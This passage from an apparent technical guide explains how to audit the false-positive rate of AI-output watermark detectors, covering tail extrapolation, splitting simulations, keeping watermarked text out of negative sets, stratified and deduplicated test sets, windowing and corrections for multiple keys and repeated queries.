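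The scale σ describes the typical size of the excesses, and the shape ξ describes how quickly the tail thins out. When ξ is zero, the tail is exponential. A positive ξ means a heavier tail, and a negative ξ means the scores have an upper limit. Engineers use this method to set damage alarms for aircraft parts, where the permitted false-alarm rates can be as low as one in a billion.

The estimate depends strongly on ξ. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 passages score above u and that an exponential tail would put the FPR at the detector's threshold at 10 per million. With the same σ, a ξ of 0.1 would raise the estimate to about 50 per million, and a ξ of −0.1 would lower it to 0.08 per million. The data only partly constrain ξ. Under the usual large-sample approximation, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the FPR in this example is about 26 per million. If the detector had flagged none of the 100,000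 passages, the rule of three would have given a bound of 30 per million, so the extrapolation adds little.

The method also assumes that the passages are independent and that u is high enough for the generalised Pareto shape to fit. An auditor can't fully check either assumption with a small sample, but can repeat the calculation with several cutoffs and distrust the estimate if it keeps changing. A stable estimate may still be wrong. Even if the scores followed a bell curve exactly and the sample were unlimited, a fit that matched the mean and variance of the excesses in the top 1% would estimate a true rate of 10 per million as about 7.7 per million. Green counts are also harder to fit because they are whole numbers. In the running example, the top 1% starts at about 147 green tokens and the threshold is 163, which leaves only sixteen steps for a smooth curve to describe.

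A more serious failure occurs when the rare high scores have a different cause from the ordinary ones. Suppose that one passage in 50,000 is a form or list that repeats a single phrase, and that the key in use makes nearly every token in that phrase green. These passages alone would produce an FPR of 2 in 100,000, twice the advertised rate. About two in three samples of 20,000 passages would contain none of them. A curve fitted to such a sample would describe the tail of ordinary prose well but would not reveal the problem. Tail extrapolation can therefore help find a detector that is clearly too lenient and decide how large a counting test should be, but it isn't enough by itself to certify a rate of one in 100,000.

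### Simulating rare false positives

An auditor who can generate unmarked content instead of collecting it can use a much faster method, which grew out of frustration with claims that nobody could check. In *Estimating the Probability of False Alarm for a Zero-Bit Watermarking Technique*, Furon, Jégourel and colleagues (2009) complained that technology providers reported either high error rates, which they could measure accurately, or low ones that they had measured very badly. A designer whose watermark did poorly in a robustness contest could always reply that it had a lower false-positive rate than its rivals, and nobody could disprove this for rates below one in a million.

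Their method, which Cérou and colleagues had described in more detail a year earlier, is called splitting. It replaces one very rare event with a series of common ones. The chance of tossing 17 heads in a row is hard to measure by counting successful series, but easy to work out from the chance of one more head after each success. For a watermark detector, the procedure is as follows:

1. The auditor generates a few thousand random items from a statistical model of unmarked content and computes their scores.
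2. The software sets an intermediate threshold that half the items exceed, and discards the rest.
3. It fills the empty places with copies of the surviving items and changes each copy slightly at random. The changes must leave the overall distribution of unmarked content as it was. If a changed copy falls below the intermediate threshold, the software restores the original.
4. It raises the intermediate threshold until only half of this new population exceeds it, and repeats the process until it reaches the detector's real threshold.

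To get the estimated FPR, multiply the share of items above the real threshold in the last round by one half for each completed round. Estimating a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 17 rounds, so with 2,000 items the detector has to run about 34,000 times. The relative standard deviation would be about 9% by Cérou and colleagues' formula, although they found that it is somewhat larger in practice. Plain counting would need about 12 million runs for the same precision.

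Cérou and colleagues tested the method on a simple detector for which they could calculate the exact FPR, 4.7 in 100 billion. They repeated the estimate 1,000 times, with about 430,000 detector runs each, and every result fell between 3.6 and 6.0 in 100 billion. They estimated that plain counting would need more than two trillion runs for similar precision. The method tends to overestimate the rate slightly, which is safer for an audit than underestimating it. *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (2015) covers later variants without this bias.

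The size of the random changes needs careful tuning. If the changes are too large, almost every changed copy falls below the intermediate threshold and the software keeps restoring the same originals. If they are too small, the copies hardly differ from the originals, and the scores never rise much above the best one in the first batch. In both cases the intermediate threshold stops rising, but each further round still halves the estimate, pushing it towards zero. The 2009 version stops after a fixed number of rounds and reports an FPR of zero if it has not reached the detector's threshold, which an auditor could mistake for an excellent result. To prevent this, both papers suggest starting with large changes and reducing their size whenever the software rejects more than 70% of them.

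Even a well-tuned simulation measures the FPR only for the content that its model generates. Cérou and colleagues used random numbers from a bell curve, which are easy to generate and to change without altering their distribution. No comparable model exists for the essays, emails and legal notices that people write. For the 256-token detector, the obvious model is 256 coin tosses, one for each token's colour, and the random change would be to toss a few coins again. Splitting would then return about 7 per million at a threshold of 163, the same as the binomial formula, because both assume that the colours are independent. The auditor could instead have an unwatermarked language model generate the passages and rewrite part of each one at every round. These passages would include some of the repetition found in real prose, but the result would apply to that model's writing, and the advertised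 rate also has to hold for text written by people.

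## Choosing the unmarked content to test on

To test the advertised rate of one in 100,000, the auditor in the running example needs up to 1,945,000 passages that are free of the watermark and resemble what people will submit to the detector. Meeting both requirements is hard because old text is the easiest to prove unmarked, but people mostly submit new text.

### Keeping watermarked text out

Suppose that a share c of the supposed negatives carries the watermark after all. Correct flags on those items then count as false positives, and on average the measured rate will be

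(1 − c) × FPR + c × TPR.

If one in 10,000 passages in a supposedly unmarked test set is watermarked, a detector with an FPR of one in 100,000 and a TPR of 70% would flag about 8 passages in 100,000. In a set of 1,945,000 passages, about 195 would be watermarked, and the detector would flag about 136 of them. It would therefore fail a test that allows 12 flags even if it never flagged an unmarked passage. To keep the expected number of flagged watermarked passages below one, no more than about one passage in 1.4 million can be watermarked.

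Text written before the provider generated its key cannot carry that key's watermark, so a date is the simplest proof that text is unmarked. Google has watermarked Gemini's text since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude's Text Watermarks Work*. Claude's watermark began with models launched after August 2, 2026, and OpenAI's textGrain followed in October. A launch date isn't always a safe cut-off, because companies run trials before launch. Anthropic mentions that Google DeepMind tested SynthID-Text on part of Gemini's live traffic for its 2024 paper. The auditor should therefore ask when the provider first used the key. A copy in a dated web archive is better evidence than the date printed on a page, because somebody may have rewritten the page since.

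For recent text, the auditor can rely on a known origin instead, such as essays that students wrote by hand in a supervised exam. An author's assurance is weaker evidence. CEPA, a think tank, gives the example of an analyst who spends a week on research, works in a second language and has an AI model polish the wording. Even if the model rewrites every sentence, the analyst could honestly call the report their own work, although it would carry the watermark. Recent writing by non-native speakers is therefore especially likely to contaminate a negative set. Code is less of a risk because, as Anthropic explains, it leaves the model fewer free choices and usually carries less of the watermark.

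Negative sets also need AI-generated text without the watermark. An auditor can generate some through OpenAI's API, where the watermark is optional. Anthropic marks Claude's output everywhere, so an outsider would need the company's help or outputs saved before the watermark launched. Models that anyone can download are another source, but some may have been trained on watermarked text. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang et al., 2026) presents a watermark from Meta that leaves a detectable trace in models trained on watermarked text. Text from such a model depends on the key, so it doesn't count as unmarked even though the watermarked model never wrote it. A model whose training data predate the watermark is safer.

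Researchers who generate their own keys avoid contamination because no deployed model has used those keys to watermark text. Auditors of a deployed detector must use the provider's real key, so their supposedly unmarked test set may include text watermarked with that key.

Old content, however, lacks recent topics, names and formatting habits. Dao and colleagues found that, for several watermarks, thresholds set on one year's web text fitted later years less and less well. The auditor can check for a shift in the share of green tokens with a fairly small sample of recent text of known origin. In 2,000 passages of 256 tokens, chance alone would move this share by only about 0.07 percentage points if the colours are independent, so a rise from 50% to 51%, which would roughly quadruple the FPR, would be obvious. But this check could easily miss a rare new kind of document with very high scores,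 so the main test should include as much recent text as the auditor can verify.

### Reviewing flagged passages without bias

When a detector flags a supposedly unmarked passage, reviewers may wrongly assume that somebody used AI to write it, which makes the detector's FPR look lower than it is. Suppose the true FPR is exactly one in 100,000, so the detector flags about 19 of 1,945,000 unmarked passages on average. It should pass the 12-flag test, which allows at most 12 flags, only 5% of the time. If reviewers look only at the flagged passages and wrongly dismiss 40% of them as contamination, its chance of passing rises to about 61%.

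The exclusion rules, fixed before the test, should name the evidence that justifies removing a passage. A publication date after the cut-off or an edit history that shows AI assistance would qualify, but a high detector score or robotic-sounding prose would not. The reviewers then receive the flagged passages, without scores, mixed with perhaps ten times as many unflagged ones from the same sources. If they find watermarked text, the auditor removes everything from that source, including passages the detector did not flag. A passage of uncertain origin stays in the count as a false positive. Some bias remains because the reviewers see every flagged passage but only a sample of the others, so the auditor should publish the false-positive count before and after exclusions.

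The auditor cannot clean the set in advance by running the detector and discarding whatever it flags, because this would remove the false positives along with the watermarked content. Other provenance signals can help, but only when they are present. According to an OpenAI help page, the company's tool may find no signal in a file that its own products made, for instance because an upload stripped the metadata or compression weakened the watermark.

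### Which kinds of content to include

A detector can be accurate on one kind of text and very inaccurate on another. Dao and colleagues set the threshold of a SynthID-Text detector on web pages for a nominal rate of 1%, and it then flagged about a third of Python files. Auditors therefore divide the negative set into groups, which statisticians call strata, and measure the rate in each. For a general-purpose text detector, a reasonable division would be:

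| Kind of text | Why it needs its own test | Sources of unmarked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English prose | It makes up most of what many detectors check | Archived news, books and web pages |
| Other languages | The tokenizer may split words into more pieces, so 256 tokens cover less text | Parliamentary records, archived foreign news |
| Code | Files share commands, licence headers and templates | Dated copies of code repositories |
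| Legal and template text | Whole clauses recur in different documents | Older court opinions, patents and contracts |
| Lists and tables | A few words or symbols recur in a fixed pattern | Older catalogues and timetables |
| English by non-native writers | An average over all writers could hide a higher rate | Supervised exams, older essay collections |
| Unmarked AI output | People will often test it, and a flag would name the wrong provider | Output generated with the mark off |
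| Output with other providers' marks | The detector must respond only to its own key | New output from those providers |

Repetition matters in several of these rows because a repeated phrase can count as the same evidence many times over.

The last row is useful even though each provider should have its own key. If Google and Anthropic, which both use SynthID-Text, shared a key by mistake, a test on each other's output would reveal it. Another provider's watermark can also affect the test by changing the text. Sander and colleagues note that the original Gumbel-max scheme can trap a model in a loop when a phrase recurs, because the same preceding tokens always produce the same pseudorandom numbers. Output with that watermark may therefore be more repetitive than ordinary AI text.

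A detector that accepts passages of any length needs separate tests for short and long ones. Document length matters even when all passages are the same length, as in the running example, where each has 256 tokens. A passage from a short email may include a greeting, a signature and a legal notice, while one from the middle of a novel contains only prose. The auditor should therefore draw from both short and long documents in every group.

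For images, the strata should include ordinary photographs, scanned pages, screenshots and medical images. Scans and screenshots often have large areas of a single colour, and X-rays have no colour, so a network trained to read watermarks in photographs may behave differently on them. Dao and colleagues tested Tree-Ring, which hides a pattern in the random noise from which an image generator starts. At a nominal false-positive rate of 1%, the detector flagged on average 0.29% of everyday photographs and 0.48% of chest X-rays, a rate about 1.7 times as high.

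Two more strata should cover photographs processed by phones, which merge exposures, sharpen edges and smooth noise, and by messaging apps, which shrink and recompress files. These photographs belong in the test unless a generative editing tool on the phone has added a watermark. AI images also need to be checked for watermarks. OpenAI's images carry SynthID, for example, so a SynthID detector that flags one is correct even though Google's model did not make the image.

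### Removing near-duplicates

Copies make a negative set look larger than it is. If a set of 300,000 passages contains three copies each of 100,000 different ones, zero flags supports an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the false-positive rate, rather than 1 in 100,000. If the detector flags a press release that appears on 40 websites, the auditor counts one error as 40 false positives.

Exact copies are easy to find by comparing hashes of the text after removing differences in spacing and capitals. For near-copies, software can break each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words, and compare the sets of runs A and B from two documents:

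similarity = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

An auditor can measure the similarity of two documents by dividing the number of runs of text they share by the number that appear in either. The auditor might keep only one of any two documents whose similarity exceeds 0.8. With millions of documents, MinHash can estimate the similarity from short summaries, which avoids comparing every pair in full. For images, a perceptual hash gives similar values to resized or recompressed versions of one picture. The auditor can still use several versions of a photograph to test recompression, but must not count them as independent photographs.

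The auditor must choose the similarity limit and remove the copies before scoring anything. Otherwise, the choice of which copy to keep could favour the detector.

People do submit text full of standard phrases, so an auditor who deleted every licence header and contract clause that occurs more than once would leave out the content most likely to cause false positives. It is better to remove near-copies of whole documents but keep phrases that otherwise different documents share. Dao and colleagues' Python files had already been deduplicated but still shared licence headers and templates, which shows that removing near-copies need not remove shared phrases.

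### Combining the strata into one rate

The overall FPR is the average of the rates in the strata, weighted by how often people submit each kind of content:

overall FPR = w₁ × FPR₁ + w₂ × FPR₂ + …

Here w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of the unmarked items submitted to the detector, and they add up to 1. Suppose 95% of passages are prose, with an FPR of one in 100,000, and 5% are code, with an FPR of one in 1,000. The overall FPR is then 0.95 × 0.00001 + 0.05 × 0.001, or about 6 in 100,000, and code produces 84% of the false flags.

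The mix of passages in the test set can hide or exaggerate this problem. A test on prose alone would give a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 and appear to confirm the advertised rate. A test with equal numbers of prose and code passages would give about 50 in 100,000 if the auditor divided total flags by total passages. Measuring each stratum separately and then applying the weights gives the right average, however many passages the auditor took from each.

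The weights differ between users. For example, in a computing department where 60% of submissions are code, the same detector has an overall FPR of about 60 in 100,000. A published audit should therefore give the rate for each stratum so that users can apply their own weights.

If the auditor mainly wants a precise overall rate, error-prone content should make up a larger share of the test than of users' submissions. The most efficient test samples each stratum roughly in proportion to its weight times the square root of its FPR. In the example, about a third of the test passages should be code, although code makes up a twentieth of submissions. The auditor first needs a small pilot test to estimate each stratum's FPR.

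### Why the worst stratum matters too

In this example, almost no student's risk is close to the average of 6 in 100,000. A student who hands in ten pieces of prose a year has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being falsely flagged that year, compared with about 1 in 100 for a student who hands in ten pieces of code. The low rate on prose does not protect the student who submits code, so an audit of a detector used for accusations should report the rate for the worst stratum as well as the average, and the advertised limit should apply to both.

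This makes the audit much larger, because each stratum needs enough passages to confirm the limit by itself. With the eight kinds of text in the table, the zero-failure plan requires 2.4 million passages instead of 300,000. Even a detector with a true rate of one in a million in every stratum, a tenth of the limit, would pass all eight tests only about 9% of the time.

Larger tests solve this, at a price that depends on the detector's margin:

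| True FPR in every stratum | Passages per stratum | False positives allowed in each | Total passages | Chance of passing all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 916,000 | 4 | 7.3 million | 98% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1,945,000 | 12 | 15.6 million | 20% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 3.7 million | 27 | 30 million | about 80% |

The auditor doesn't need a stricter standard to account for running eight tests. A detector that exceeds the limit in any stratum has at most a 5% chance of passing that stratum's test, so it has at most a 5% chance of passing all eight. The highest measured rate needs more caution, because chance may partly explain why that stratum had the most flags. Publishing the rate and confidence interval for every stratum lets readers judge this.

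Few auditors will find a million independent passages by non-native writers that are certain to be unmarked. For a scarce stratum, they can confirm and report a looser limit, such as one in 10,000 with 30,000 passages and no flags. Small samples can also expose serious faults. At an FPR of one in 1,000, a sample of 5,000 code passages would produce at least one flag more than 99% of the time. In the running example, the auditor could start with a pilot test of 5,000 passages from each stratum and collect the full number of new passages only if no pilot test reveals a serious fault.

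### What published checks have tested

Sander and colleagues ran the largest check compared here, testing detectors on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens each, which is close to the running example in size and length. They chose Wikipedia over a set of question-and-answer texts because it offered more passages and variety. For TextSeal and the schemes they compared it with, the measured false-positive rate closely followed the nominal one down to about one in 10,000, where a million passages should produce about 100 flags. This is good evidence for encyclopedia prose, but Wikipedia contains no student essays or emails, and its editors impose a common style.

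Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *HATS*, mixed more sources but used far fewer texts. They drew 600 texts of about 250 tokens from Wikipedia articles, film reviews, news stories and business reviews, and described the mixture as strongly representative. Their own detector flagged 3 of the texts, which gives a 95% interval for its FPR of about 0.1% to 1.5%. The four other detectors flagged between 9 and 15. It would also be hard to estimate the FPR for any single source from this mixture. If each contributed about 150 texts, a source with an FPR of 1% would add only one or two flags on average. Other researchers use a single source. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2024), in *Topic-Based Watermarks for Large Language Models*, for example, took the texts for all their experiments from C4, a collection of web pages.

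Dao and colleagues covered by far the widest range:

| Check | Unmarked content | Important gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Sander and colleagues | 1 million Wikipedia passages | Code, legal text, emails, AI output |
| Hu and colleagues | 600 texts from four English sources | Code, legal text, other languages, AI output |
| Dao and colleagues, text | 10,000 documents from each of 11 collections, including web pages, code, court opinions, patents, emails, chat logs, European Parliament debates and AI-written text | Student essays, a separate group of non-native writers, output with other providers' marks |
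| Dao and colleagues, images | 5,216 to 10,000 images from each of seven collections, including photographs, X-rays, web screenshots and AI images | Scanned documents, recompressed copies |

Six of the 11 text collections come from a dataset published in 2020, long before any chatbot watermark. Some of the text is very old, and the emails come from Enron, which collapsed in 2001. Dao and colleagues took only the first 1,000 tokens of each document, which gives titles and licence headers more weight than they have in whole documents. They applied heavy JPEG compression to watermarked images to see whether the mark survived, but the unmarked sets include no images compressed the same way.

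The size of each collection also limits how low a rate such a test could confirm. With 10,000 documents and no flags, an auditor could confirm an FPR of at most 3 in 10,000, which is 30 times the limit in the running example. Dao and colleagues tested nominal rates of 1% and 5%, and their collections are large enough for those rates. They had no access to the content that deployed detectors receive, which they expect to vary more than their public collections do. The companies that run the detectors could publish the mix of languages, lengths and document types they receive without releasing anyone's text, and outside auditors could then choose realistic weights.

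## Cutting windows and counting every chance to flag

The detector in the running example scores 256-token passages, but an archive of unmarked text holds emails, essays and whole books. How the auditor cuts these documents into windows determines which false-positive rate the test measures and how much evidence each window adds. A deployed detector may also cut documents into windows and flag any document in which at least one window scores high enough, so each extra window adds another chance of a false positive.

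### One window per document or many

The simplest plan is to take one window from a random position in each document. If the documents are unrelated, the exact confidence intervals for independent passages apply unchanged. This plan estimates how often the detector flags a random passage from a random document, so a short email counts as much as a novel.

Cutting each document from end to end into disjoint windows gives every window the same weight, so long documents count for more in the average. Suppose half the documents are emails of one window each, with an FPR of 3 in 100,000, and half are reports of 20 windows each, with an FPR of 1 in 100,000. Taking one window per document gives an average rate of 2 in 100,000, which suits a detector into which people paste one passage from each document. Using all the windows gives about 1.1 in 100,000, which suits a service that splits everything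 it receives and treats each piece as a separate item.

Overlapping windows add many more items but little evidence. A 2,000-token document contains seven disjoint 256-token windows and 1,745 overlapping ones. Both sets estimate nearly the same average rate, but neighbouring overlapping windows share 255 tokens, so their false positives come in bursts. At the example's threshold of 163 green tokens, a burst would average about 16 flags even if all token colours were independent.

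The auditor should cut each window at a random position because documents often open with titles, greetings or licence headers. The auditor should also give the detector only the text of the window, as a user would. Without the preceding text, the tokenizer may split the first word differently, and the first token has no predecessor to determine its green list.

### The design effect

Windows from one document share names, phrases and formatting, so a document that produces one false positive is more likely to produce another. Suppose the auditor takes m windows from each document, the detector flags each window with probability p, and the flags on any two windows of a document have correlation r. Each flag, counted as 0 or 1, has variance v = p(1 − p). The variance of the number of flags in a document is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

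mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv × (1 + (m − 1)r).

If the windows were independent, the variance would be mv. Correlation multiplies it by 1 + (m − 1)r, which is called the design effect. Dividing the number of windows by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With 100 windows per document and r = 0.05, the design effect is 5.95, so a million windows have an effective sample size of about 168,000. If the detector flags none of the million, the one-sided 95% upper bound on its FPR is about 18 per million, compared with 3 per million for independent windows. That is too high to confirm a rate of one in 100,000.

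When flags are rare, r is almost exactly the chance that the detector flags a second window of a document, given that it has flagged a first. If r is 0.05, that chance is 5,000 times the advertised rate, and for each window the detector flags, it also flags on average about five of the other 99.

More windows per document help less and less. With 10,000 documents and r = 0.05, the effective sample sizes are:

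| Windows per document | Total windows | Design effect | Equivalent independent windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 1.45 | 69,000 |
| 100 | 1,000,000 | 5.95 | 168,000 |
| No limit | No limit | No limit | At most 200,000 |

The ceiling is the number of documents divided by r, so these 10,000 documents, however long, could never provide the equivalent of the 300,000 independent windows that the zero-failure test requires. At 100 windows per document, the auditor would need about 17,800 documents.

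### Resampling whole documents

The correlation is rarely known in advance. An auditor with plenty of false positives can avoid estimating it by using the bootstrap, a method that draws new samples from the test data:

1. From the N documents in the test, the software draws N at random, returning each to the pool after it is drawn, so some appear several times and others not at all.
2. It keeps every window of each document drawn, and calculates the FPR.
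3. It repeats these steps perhaps 10,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling whole documents keeps each document's windows together, so the interval widens when false positives cluster within documents. Resampling individual windows would break up those clusters and make the interval too narrow.

The bootstrap is least reliable for a detector good enough to pass the audit, because it can only resample what the test found, and such a detector produces few flags. If the detector flagged nothing, every resample has an FPR of zero, and the interval contains only zero. If a test of a million windows produced a single flag, about 37% of resamples would omit the document containing it, and the interval would end at 3 per million. The exact interval for one flag in a million independent windows reaches 5.6 per million. With ten flagged documents, each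 containing one flag, the two upper ends are much closer, at 17 and 18.4 per million.

When flags are few, the auditor can count the documents with at least one flagged window and calculate an exact confidence interval for their share. If every document contributes the same number of windows, the interval's upper end is also an upper bound on the FPR per window, because the average share of flagged windows can't exceed the share of documents that have any. This bound is loose, so confirming a per-window FPR of at most one in 100,000 this way takes 300,000 documents.

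Another option is to estimate the design effect at a looser threshold, such as one with an FPR of 1%, where flags are more common. If k is the number of flags in each document, the design effect is roughly the sum of k² divided by the sum of k. For example, if 20 documents have one flag each and two have ten each, the estimate is 220/40, or 5.5. But clustering can change at stricter thresholds, where a few repetitive forms may account for most of the flags.

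For the running example, the auditor should therefore take one random window from each of 1,945,000 documents where the archive allows. Extra windows from the same document are useful in pilot tests and for finding kinds of text prone to false positives.

### Matching the length that people submit

A result for 256-token windows does not carry over to other lengths, because a small bias in unmarked text, like the watermark itself, is easier to detect in a longer passage. Suppose the key and the text together make 51% of unmarked tokens green instead of 50%. At a nominal rate of one in 100,000, this bias roughly doubles the FPR for passages of 64 tokens, quadruples it for 256 tokens, and multiplies it by about 14 for 1,024 tokens.

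If the detector accepts text of any length, the auditor should draw the test lengths from the service's records of what people submit. Joining short emails to fill a 256-token window would create passages that nobody submits, and discarding the emails would leave the detector untested on short text.

### When one document gets 1,745 tests

A detector that scores a long document as a whole can miss a watermarked paragraph because the surrounding text dilutes it. Many detectors therefore search the document for watermarked passages. Testing a 256-token window at every position in a 2,000-token document takes 1,745 tests. If each has an FPR of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one false positive is at most 1,745 × 0.00001, or about 1.7%. This is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens can't exceed the sum of their probabilities.

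The Bonferroni correction uses this bound to set a stricter limit for each test. To keep the rate per document at α with M tests, the detector flags a window only if its p-value is at most α/M. The Šidák correction uses the slightly more generous limit

1 − (1 − α)^(1/M),

which is exact for independent tests. For α = 5% and 1,745 tests, the limits are 2.87 and 2.94 in 100,000. For α = one in 100,000, both are about 5.7 in a billion. Bonferroni is the better choice at such low rates, because it holds however the tests depend on one another and costs practically nothing extra.

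Either correction makes watermarked text harder to detect. In the example, the threshold rises from 163 to 174 green tokens. If 65% of watermarked tokens are green, the chance that a window exactly covering a watermarked passage reaches the threshold falls from about 70% to 18%.

Much of this loss is unnecessary, because overlapping windows repeat nearly the same test. If colours are independent, a standard approximation for moving windows makes the 1,745 tests equivalent to about 100 independent ones. Without any correction, the detector would then flag about 0.1% of unmarked documents instead of 1.7%. That is still 100 times the advertised rate, and a university that checked 200,000 such essays a year would falsely flag about 200 instead of two. Under the same approximation, a threshold of 171 would be enough to keep the rate per document below one in 100,000, and about 30% of the watermarked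 windows would reach it.

That lower threshold relies on an idealised model of the text. The reliable way to check it is to run the complete procedure, with every window, length and correction, on whole unwatermarked documents and count how many it flags. This test counts each document once, so the advertised rate must also be per document.

*Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) adds SynthID's watermark to two models that write DNA six bases at a time. A verifier who receives a DNA sequence doesn't know where the generated part starts or which strand it is on, so the detector tries every starting base on both strands with four window lengths. For a sequence of 3,456 bases, this makes 16,136 tests. The paper applies a Bonferroni correction for all of them, with a target false-positive rate of 1% per sequence.

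Provatas and colleagues then ran the whole search on ordinary sequences that the models had written from 1,544 prompts. Each prompt had produced two sequences, which might resemble each other, so the team treated the prompt as the independent unit and counted a false positive if the detector flagged either sequence. The highest upper bound on the false-positive rate was 0.850%, which corresponds to seven flagged prompts, or roughly 0.2% of sequences. The search was well within its target, as expected from a Bonferroni correction with overlapping windows. But even if the detector had flagged none, 1,544 prompts would have been too few to confirm a rate much below 0.2%.

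### Searches that locate the watermark

Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced an early windowed detector, WinMax, in their 2023 study of reliability. It calculates the z-score for every continuous stretch of a text and keeps the highest. A text of 2,000 tokens has almost two million such stretches. If half the vocabulary is green, 16 green tokens in a row are enough for a z of 4, and about 1.5% of unmarked 2,000-token texts would contain such a run by chance. The usual threshold therefore doesn't work, and the researchers set a new one from the scores of unmarked text. They plotted detection rates down to an FPR of 0.1%, but guaranteed only somewhat more than 500 unmarked samples, so the thresholds for the lowest FPRs depend on very few scores. WinMax clearly outperformed the ordinary test only when about 10% of the text was still watermarked.

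The detector for TextSeal, Meta's watermark, runs far fewer tests. Its window lengths double from 64 tokens upwards, and each window starts half a length after the previous one, so a 2,000-token document has 113 windows. Sander and colleagues combine a test on the whole text, one on the best single window, and one on up to five separate windows together. They correct for the number of windows or combinations, then multiply the smallest p-value by three because it is the best of three results. To keep the FPR at one in 100,000 per document, the best single window needs an uncorrected p-value of about 3 in 100 million. A combination of three windows needs about 3 in a trillion, because there are 234,136 ways to choose them.

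The search helps when the watermark is concentrated in one part of the text. The researchers hid 400 watermarked tokens in Wikipedia texts of increasing length. The whole-text test no longer reached a p-value of 1% beyond about 4,000 tokens, while the search still gave p-values below 0.01% at 12,000 tokens. When they split the 400 tokens into five pieces within an 8,000-token document, the pieces were too short to give low p-values after the correction.

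Sander and colleagues prove that their correction limits the chance of falsely flagging a human-written document of any length, assuming each window's p-value is correct. Their published check of a million passages covered only single windows of fixed length. Correcting for a search also makes p-value errors more harmful, because it moves the threshold further into the tail. In the running example, a green share of 51% instead of 50% multiplies one window's FPR by about four at the ordinary threshold and by about six at the corrected one.

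The guarantee also doesn't cover the sentences TextSeal highlights. After flagging a document, the detector drops the corrections and marks every stretch whose smoothed score is high enough. A student who used Claude for one paragraph might therefore see their own sentences highlighted too.

Some newer methods limit this error directly by controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported material that is unmarked. Wang, Ma and Ma (2026), in *Query-efficient scan-and-search watermark localization*, divide a document into blocks and weight each wrongly reported block by its length. They measure evidence with e-values, non-negative numbers that average at most 1 on unmarked text, so the chance that unmarked text gets an e-value of 160 or more is at most 1 in 160. The detector can choose which tokens to check next based on what it has found, and the blocks need not be independent.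 In one experiment, it found 90% of the watermarked text after checking 23% of the tokens, while an earlier method needed to check about 90%.

The false discovery rate is easy to confuse with the FPR. If a document contains no watermark, anything the detector reports is false. A false discovery limit of 5%, which Wang and colleagues describe as common, therefore allows the detector to report something in up to 5% of unmarked documents, 5,000 times the advertised rate in the example. To guarantee an FPR of one in 100,000, the operator would have to set the false discovery limit to one in 100,000. The detector also multiplies the e-values within a block, so each must average at most 1 given those already seen. A repeated phrase that yields the same score every time would violate this condition unless the detector counted it only once.

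Choosing a passage for its high score and then testing it on that same score is another source of error. *FissionGuard* (2026) addresses this by using separate evidence to find a passage and to test it. It also tests whether the watermarked share of a passage exceeds a stated level, since a few strongly watermarked tokens can prove that a watermark is present without showing that it covers most of the passage.

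### Many keys and many messages

A provider may want to know which customer generated a text as well as whether its model did. It can give each customer a separate key, or hide an account number in the text as a multi-bit message. If the detector tries every key and keeps the highest score, each key adds another chance of a false positive, which would wrongly link the text to a particular customer.

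Fu and Russell (2025), in *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem*, bound the resulting FPR by

1 − (1 − q)^K,

where K is the number of keys and q is a bound on the FPR for one key. They describe the growth as exponential, but while Kq is small, the bound grows in proportion to the number of keys. In their experiment, the FPR rose from 17.8% with 20 keys to 29.5% with 2,000. They had tuned the thresholds on 500 samples instead of fixing a low FPR, so these figures show the direction of the effect but can't be used to predict it at one in 100,000.

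Different keys produce nearly unrelated green lists for the same text, so the Bonferroni correction is only slightly stricter than necessary here, unlike with overlapping windows. With a million customers and an overall false-positive limit of one in 100,000, each key's limit is one in 100 billion. A 256-token passage then needs 182 green tokens to be flagged, and only about 2% of watermarked passages of that length would have that many. The average watermarked passage would reach the threshold only at about 500 tokens, compared with 200 for a single key.

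Fu and Russell's remedy is to use some tokens for a watermark common to all customers and the rest to identify the customer. The common watermark alone decides whether to flag the text, so the number of customers no longer affects the FPR. In their main test, with 1,000 identities, this reduced the FPR from 23.1% to 10.9%. Fewer tokens remained to identify the customer, and the share of texts with a fully correct answer fell from 75.4% to 71.5%.

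Some detectors search over messages and positions at once. In the scheme that Kordi Boroujeny, Jiang and colleagues (2024) describe in *Multi-Bit Distortion-Free Watermarking for Large Language Models*, a text opens with an unmarked stretch of unknown length, and that stretch helps to determine the later random numbers. The detector tries every possible length and every message, and corrects the smallest p-value p to

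1 − (1 − |M|p)^(L − h).

Here |M| is the number of messages, L is the length of the text in bits, and h is the number of preceding bits used as context. The formula combines a union bound over messages with a Šidák correction over lengths. At 17 bits per token, a 256-token passage with a 4-bit message has about 68,000 combinations of message and length. Kordi Boroujeny and colleagues tested how accurately their decoder recovers messages from simulated text, but did not report a measured FPR.

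A faster decoder doesn't remove this problem. *XMARK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) notes that an 8-bit message allows only 256 values, too few for most user IDs, and that some earlier decoders have to try every message. Its decoder splits the message into small blocks and picks the best-fitting value for each, which took 0.08 seconds in the paper's test, against 16 seconds for one of the exhaustive methods. But picking the best value for every block still means choosing among all possible messages. The decoder also returns a message for any text, marked or not, so a separate test has to establish that there is a watermark. The paper's main results give the share of bits recovered from watermarked text, which doesn't measure the FPR.

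In an investigation, the provider needs to correct for the number of keys it tried. If it already suspected one customer because of other evidence and tested only that customer's key, it doesn't need to correct for the others. If it searched all customers' keys and reported only the match, the uncorrected p-value for that key would greatly exaggerate the evidence.

### Repeated queries by one user

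Users can create the same problem even if the software doesn't search. A suspicious teacher may test the whole essay, then each paragraph, then an earlier draft. If each of 20 different excerpts has a one in 100,000 chance of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false flag can be as high as one in 5,000. Running the text through several companies' detectors adds further chances. Submitting an identical text twice adds none if the detector always gives the same answer.

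The detector can't correct for attempts it has no record of. An operator can log each account's queries and show the number of related attempts beside each result. An institution can also require staff to choose which text to test before they see any score, and to keep every result, including negative ones.

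## Checking the detector's p-values against unmarked content

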